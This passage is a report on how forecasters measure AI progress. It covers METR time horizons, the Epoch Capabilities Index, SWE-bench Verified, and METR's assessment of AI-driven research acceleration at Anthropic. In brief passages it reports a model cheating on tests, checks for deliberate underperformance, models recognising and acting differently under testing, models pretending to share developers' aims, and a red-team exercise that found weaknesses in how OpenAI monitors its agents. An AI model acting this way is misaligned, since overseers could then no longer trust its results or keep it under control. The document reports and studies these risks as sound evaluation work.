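The other obstacle is that computers can mark METR's original tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models improve fastest on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed AI tests for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at the design task. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks that depend on judgement will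 remain hard to establish, because there are few of them and people have to mark them.

METR's other main way of measuring AI's effect on programmers has also become unreliable. When METR repeated its randomised trial of AI coding tools, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they did not want to work without AI. They withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the raw results understated the speed-up. Many developers also now run AI on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

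### How much to trust the series

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's series. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites that description while arguing against the series. METR publishes its code and raw data, so outsiders have been able to check the estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about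 four months at the current rate. A constant error shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it does not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, would make the doubling time wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task gets harder for AI by an equal step each time the human time doubles. Fithian estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models instead. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. So extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.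 Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but this can't explain growth since o3, which was already past it.

Readers of the essay on the January update also noticed that the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while the 50% horizon had jumped above its earlier trend. One of them reported that METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% figures. Forecasters who follow both horizons are less likely to mistake an unreliable estimate for an acceleration.

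The larger doubt is whether these results apply to ordinary work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and found that models do worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that analysts extrapolated from public scores with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its employees' own tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

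Some of this gap probably comes from the difference in tasks, since employees hand over requests that depend on knowledge of the project. Naam also compared the companies' data with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurements. But the comparison is still a problem for anyone who uses METR's series to forecast effects on jobs or on the speed of research, because such forecasts have to convert results on tidy tasks to real ones, and if Naam is right, the conversion factor is changing within months.

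### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI took the method from educational testing, where item response theory makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is an AI model's capability (its ECI). D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how to find the values of C, D and a that together best fit all the available scores.

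Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 160, both with a = 0.1. The table shows the scores the formula gives for three models.

| Model's ECI | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 38% | 3% |
| 145 | 82% | 18% |
| 175 | 99% | 82% |

A capability index can compare an old model tested only on an easy benchmark with a new model tested only on a hard one if a model in between was tested on both. That model's two scores fix the distance between the benchmarks on the index's scale. The easy benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models, but the hard one can, so the scale can be extended as long as people keep writing harder tests. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with capability saturates quickly, while one whose scores rise gradually separates models over a wider range.

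Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the ECI chart may therefore not mean steady progress in anything a forecaster cares about. Lewis also argues that the benchmarks depend on the models, since people write tests with the current ones in mind. ECI growth roughly doubled in early 2024, at about the time METR's horizons began to grow faster, but the two series are not fully independent evidence because they follow the same models and both include many coding tests.

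Models with the same average score can also have different strengths. Epoch AI found that, after general capability, models differ most in what it jokingly named "Claudiness", a tendency to do well at tasks with many steps and less well at mathematics and images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, a pattern that one scale of difficulty cannot represent. A forecaster interested in hacking or biology would do better to follow the tests in that field.

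A high ECI also does not mean that a model is ready for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores come from different sources that did not all run the tests in the same way, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that there are fewer results for smaller models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method for detecting an acceleration looks for a single date on which the trend bends, whereas a real acceleration might build up gradually. That matters for the question of self-improving AI, where forecasters most want to see the early part of the curve. Anthropic calculates a private version of the index, AECI, that includes models it has not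 released.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from a dozen open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and edits the code. The edit counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The benchmark was the standard measure of AI coding for about two years, and the forecasts for 2025 in both the AI 2027 scenario and Epoch AI's survey used it.

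According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination), and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems and can solve 70% of the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. But if one test in ten rejects every correct answer, even a perfect programmer cannot honestly score above 90%. Faulty tests may partly explain why the best score at the end of 2025 fell short of the median forecast in that survey.

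Companies also choose what to report. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 71.5%. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with a single attempt and 80.2% when the system made several attempts and picked the best. That 7.5-point difference is larger than most of the gains between successive models that year. If a public repository copies its scores from company announcements, a trend line through them mixes changes in the models with changes in the test conditions.

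Code that passes the tests may also fall short of what a project would accept. METR found that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed, according to the summary in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They usually objected that the code was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions.

Forecasters can still use the benchmark's results from the years when scores were well below the ceiling. After that, scores may level off because the test can no longer measure progress, or rise because its answers have leaked.

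### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests leading models before and after release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It also maintains Inspect, free software for running tests. METR moved its time-horizon work to it in January 2026. Shared software removes one reason that two laboratories get different scores for the same model.

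In December 2025 the institute published trends from its tests of more than 30 models. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, more slowly than in METR's series. Because the institute tested a different skill with its own tasks, its results gave forecasters a partly independent check on the general pattern of growth.

In September 2025, the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments can test any open model this way and publish as much as they like about it. To test the strongest closed models, they need the developer's cooperation or legal powers such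 as those the European Commission has had since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models itself. METR gives technical help to the Commission's AI Office and is also a partner of the British institute.

Government institutes have better information than public repositories because they get early access to some models. But they share much of what they learn only with ministers and developers, and outside forecasters benefit only when the institutes publish.

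### Months behind the companies

Public test results describe models that companies have already released, so they lag behind the best existing models. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's abilities before announcing it on 7 April 2026, and METR published the model's time horizon a month after the announcement. If a company has a model for three months before releasing it and a tester then needs six weeks, the published record is 4.5 months behind when it appears. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best existing model would then have about 2.4 times the published horizon. Forecasters can correct for a constant lag, but the lag probably varies because companies hold back some models for longer. METR also states that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

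Testing before release can shorten the lag. METR examined GPT-5 before its launch in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the benefits of that access. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. An AI system that reviewed GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, so early testing removes the weeks of delay after release but not the months before it.

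Private tasks protect against contamination. METR keeps its tasks secret and, when it tests an open model, uses only hosting companies that agree not to retain the data. But outsiders cannot inspect secret tasks for errors, and METR does make errors. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published figures.

Regularly replacing the tasks keeps a test difficult, but it can make results hard to compare over time. When METR moved to its larger task set in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, so the two sets of results can be compared. Weather centres can run one fixed version of a system over decades of archived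 observations, but nobody outside a company can rerun a model that it has withdrawn. Companies could fix this cheaply by keeping old models available to testers.

None of these remedies deals with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and it is exploring more realistic simulations and ways to detect reasoning about being tested inside the model. METR also depends on AI companies for access to the models it tests and free use of them. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes one response to this dependence, a standard called AEF-1 that sets out the independence, access and openness outside testers should have.

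## Outside evaluators inside the companies: METR at Anthropic

Public testers work months behind the companies they test. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study records of its unreleased models and ask its researchers how much of their work AI now does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and is the best published evidence on AI research acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of its supporting evidence, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

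### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks, which would cost about $215,000 at an illustrative $400,000 per person per year, roughly a third of the cost of photographing 100 data centres every month for a year. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

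*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it could ask researchers what the numbers meant. It also saw figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, along with Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

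One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. With it, METR could put a model the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones. This date is better than the launch date for estimating when AI started to help with research, because staff may use a model for months before customers do.

Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

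### About twice the old pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, describes the version Anthropic used in the spring. That version covered about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models had scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

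To look for an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a break and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR found that ratio for Anthropic's models since October 2025, which implies a pace of about two years of earlier progress per year. The ratio depends heavily on the method.

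| Analysis | Growth in capability since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow for forecasting because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 means the pace of progress has hardly changed, while 2.9 means Anthropic now achieves in one year what used to take nearly three.

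METR offered two explanations for why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the other companies' scores would be misleading. The two explanations would change a forecast in opposite directions, and the published data are not enough to show which is right.

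### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can speed up without AI doing research, for example because a company buys more chips, hires more people or finds an unusually good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

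The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more.

A rough calculation converts the guess into an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and 2.1 if it were 3. These figures assume that AI doesn't affect the other causes of the increase, which may not be true, since new staff presumably use AI too.

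So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although some researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This finding may matter more to forecasters than the estimate of the current pace, but it is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

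### An accidental data-denial test

Outsiders had been forecasting Anthropic's progress without seeing its unreleased models. METR's report added data on some of them, so we can ask how much the missing data would have improved those forecasts.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The scores of newer, unreleased models make a single jump much less plausible. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card (the technical report a company publishes with a model), to about 1.9.

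The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9. The internal data helped more in distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change of rate. If the rate had doubled for good, each following year would bring two years of progress at the old pace, instead of the one expected after a single jump, so the gap between the two forecasts would grow by a year's progress every year. A few more points on the curve therefore reduced model error, using data the company already had.

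Informed outsiders had expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before. Anyone who believed the company would have been closer to METR's result than many of the specialists. An inside evaluator is thus valuable partly because it gives forecasters a reason to believe figures that the company may already have published.

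This was a much looser test than the ones meteorologists run, because nobody made the same forecast with and without the internal data, and METR also relied on evidence the public has not seen. We also don't yet know which account is right. If the rate has doubled for good, the scores of Anthropic's public models should keep climbing at the new rate through 2027, but if it was a jump, they will go back to climbing at the old rate.

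### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts.

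Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

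That defence is stronger for methods than for results. The published chart includes points for unreleased models, so Anthropic evidently decided it could reveal their overall scores without revealing how it built them. With such scores and the dates when staff began using each model, an outsider could estimate the rate of progress every few months.

Companies can also mislead by rounding. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had said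 "roughly two".

Twice the normal pace is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

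Whether it has done so depends heavily on the earlier rate. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained rate before AI was 20% higher than that baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times becomes 1.6, short of the threshold. A longer published series would remove much of this doubt.

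The results also apply only to tasks with checkable answers, and a company can get much better at these while improving more slowly at choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR considers the link between AECI and broader ability uncertain. The results come from one company, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese developers. If Anthropic uses AI in its research more than its rivals do, its pace is a poor guide to theirs.

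METR can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions. It still criticised them in the first paragraph of the report.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress is consistent with claims that AI makes programmers ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps, each of which relies on an assumption.

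First, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the software. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software, and a the acceleration of progress as a whole. Software progress then has to speed up by a factor of

m = 1 + (a − 1)/s.

If progress has doubled, a is 2. Then m is 3 if software used to supply half the progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

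Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, using a Cobb–Douglas formula. If experiment compute grows only at its old rate, software progress rises with the square root of labour. To make software progress m times as fast, researchers must therefore work m² times as fast, or 4 to 9 times.

Third, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Hiring grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the speed-up is about tenfold, so each researcher does ten days' work in a day. A company would gain less from ten times the staff, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

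Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the formula shows how uncertain it is. The table is based on the assumption that software used to account for half of all progress, and it omits the third step.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of a factor of 1.3 or 3, so the same reasoning implies that researchers work anywhere from about 3 to 25 times as fast. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If software progress speeds up by a factor of 2.5, a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 implies that researchers work 3.7 times as fast, while a weight of 0.3 implies 21 times.

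Cotra supports the estimate by noting that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12. But both numbers are rough enough that they could agree by chance, and the staff's number comes from an informal poll.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the second step of the argument, under the assumptions in the table, researchers' speedup would have to rise from 9 times to 49 times for progress to go from twice to four times the old pace. Better AI might provide that speedup, and Kokotajlo expects something like it, while Erdil doubts that the evidence can show it. Data on how experiment compute limits research would help answer this question more directly than another estimate of the current pace, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks that METR examined.

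### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

The easiest way to measure how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and on average judged that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. According to a post quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on an online forum, an earlier system card gave a median speedup among heavy users of two times and a mean of more than three. The mean is that much higher because a few people gave very high answers. The poster, wunan, adds that such reports probably overstate the effect.

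METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to doubt the poll. Its programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the poll's figure by 1.4 would still leave a more than eightfold speed-up. But nobody knows whether the error is the same size for Anthropic's researchers, who use much stronger AI on different work, and METR's attempt to repeat the trial gave no reliable figure.

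Even accurate answers from staff about their own speed wouldn't measure how much faster research progresses. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may then wait days for the training run, and ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping. Staff don't count the time they wait for chips when asked about their own speed, so their work could be 12 times faster while overall progress doubles.

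Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The timing of the increase is more informative than its size, since a biased measure can still show when a change happened if it is applied consistently. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026.

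METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a survey of staff who used the model, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and its framing may have influenced the answers. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report rested partly on evidence readers could not see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

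### What companies could report regularly

METR's assessment describes one period at one company. A forecaster needs the same measurements repeated at regular intervals at several companies. Chan and colleagues designed their metrics of research automation for this purpose. They want to know how much of the research AI does, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps pace. They recommend that companies and outside bodies such as non-profits start tracking the metrics, with support from governments.

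One of the metrics is the capital share of research spending. If a company spends $6 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on researchers, the capital share is 75%. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 86%. A steady rise would be a sign that machines are taking over work from people, but the share would also rise if chips became more expensive. The company's finance department has the figures, and once the company is publicly traded, its accounts may reveal some of them.

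Companies have begun to publish some measurements of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic gave a snapshot of each and said that outside evaluators would monitor them. The compute measurement is close to the check that Anthropic then dropped from METR's assessment.

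OpenAI and Anthropic have also released a longer series, the trend in their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.1 gives a perplexity of about 3, meaning the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026).

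Pachocki wanted the data for a safety rule under which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan values loss as a research tool, in part because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. For forecasters, the main weakness of loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Loss figures from two companies are also hard to compare unless both test on the same text.

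| Measure | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Company finance departments | Rises when chips get dearer |
| How researchers divide their time | Staff, through surveys or work logs | Staff misjudge their own time |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the work | Company monitoring teams | Better monitoring finds more incidents |
| Share of research that AI performs | Company logs of AI use | Depends on what counts as AI doing the work |
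| Division of compute between uses | The teams that schedule chips | One training run can serve several purposes |
| Pretraining loss | Model developers | Misses progress from later training |

An outside body could not compile any of these without the companies' help. To be useful to forecasters, they would need fixed definitions, because a company could cause a jump in the series just by changing what it counted as AI-led research.

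### Terms of entry

On 15 October, two weeks before METR's assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and to know enough to recognise how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

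Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Forecasters need repeatable tests because an evaluator who investigates a different question on each visit may uncover serious problems but leave them no series to extend. Bot Mutiny describes another recent METR project, a three-week exercise with Redwood Research to find weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found some, and OpenAI reports that it has patched those affecting its live systems. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but it did not measure the pace of research.

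In mid-November OpenAI announced its own programme, which embeds assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. METR now has people in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it could use the same measure of acceleration in each, forecasters would have the first comparable figures and could begin to tell whether the 1.4 that METR found across all developers reflects a real difference between them.

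Both arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the companies. A company that found its research accelerating dangerously, or falling behind, could decline to renew the invitation. Forecasters would then lose the data when it was most informative.

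Several proposals would rely less on goodwill. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing automated research requires measuring it, so such tools would need data of the kind METR collected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September, and in November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

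For forecasters, the most useful part of Amodei's plan is that it combines resident evaluators with a waiting period. Evaluators could measure a new model before it began to speed up research, and if the law let them publish during the wait, outsiders would learn about the model up to three months before its effects showed in the next generation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Heavy reporting duties would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a small competitor, but limiting the rule to the few companies that train the largest models would avoid most of that problem.

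The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested a quicker route, which Mowshowitz supports: Congress could subpoena the unredacted report without passing a new law. But lawmakers would see only one company as it was in October 2026, and METR estimates that six months at the new pace brings as much progress as a year did before.

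## Usage records: the Anthropic Economic Index

METR's assessment covers how one AI company uses AI in its own research. The companies that sell AI have the fullest records of how the rest of the economy uses it, because every request to their models passes through their computers. These records are called usage telemetry. Since 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of its records in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index.

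Most of the data come from two products. Claude.ai is the chatbot people use in a browser or an app. The API (application programming interface) lets a firm's own software send requests to Claude, so its data mostly reflect business use.

### How Anthropic builds the index

The January 2026 report *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) uses random samples of one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. An API record is a single request and its answer, so a long exchange appears as several unconnected records.

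Claude then read every item and answered a fixed list of questions about it. For one question, it matched the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The most common match is "Modifying software to correct errors." For another, it chose one of five answers, in two groups, to describe how the person and Claude divided the work.

| Type | Group | What the person does |
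|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little further input |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and reports back how the result worked |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for comments on their own work |

Software groups similar answers, and Claude then writes a short description of each group, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts, and no member of staff reads the conversations. Anthropic drops any country or task with too few conversations or users, then publishes the remaining figures for anyone to download.

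### What the reports found

In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) published its first data on business customers. Automation accounted for 77% of API traffic and augmentation for 12%, while Claude.ai conversations were split almost evenly between the two. On Claude.ai, the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Anthropic thought this might show growing trust in AI.

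The next report showed how risky it would have been to extend that trend.

| Claude.ai data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation | Ten commonest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 23% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | 24% |

The directive share fell to 32% in November, whereas a straight line through the first two readings would have put it at about 44%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to work with Claude instead of delegating to it. The company still saw a slower underlying trend towards automation.

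The January report also introduced measures of autonomy and success. Autonomy is how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and it averaged about 3.5 on Claude.ai. It differs from automation. For example, a request to translate a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records as successful.

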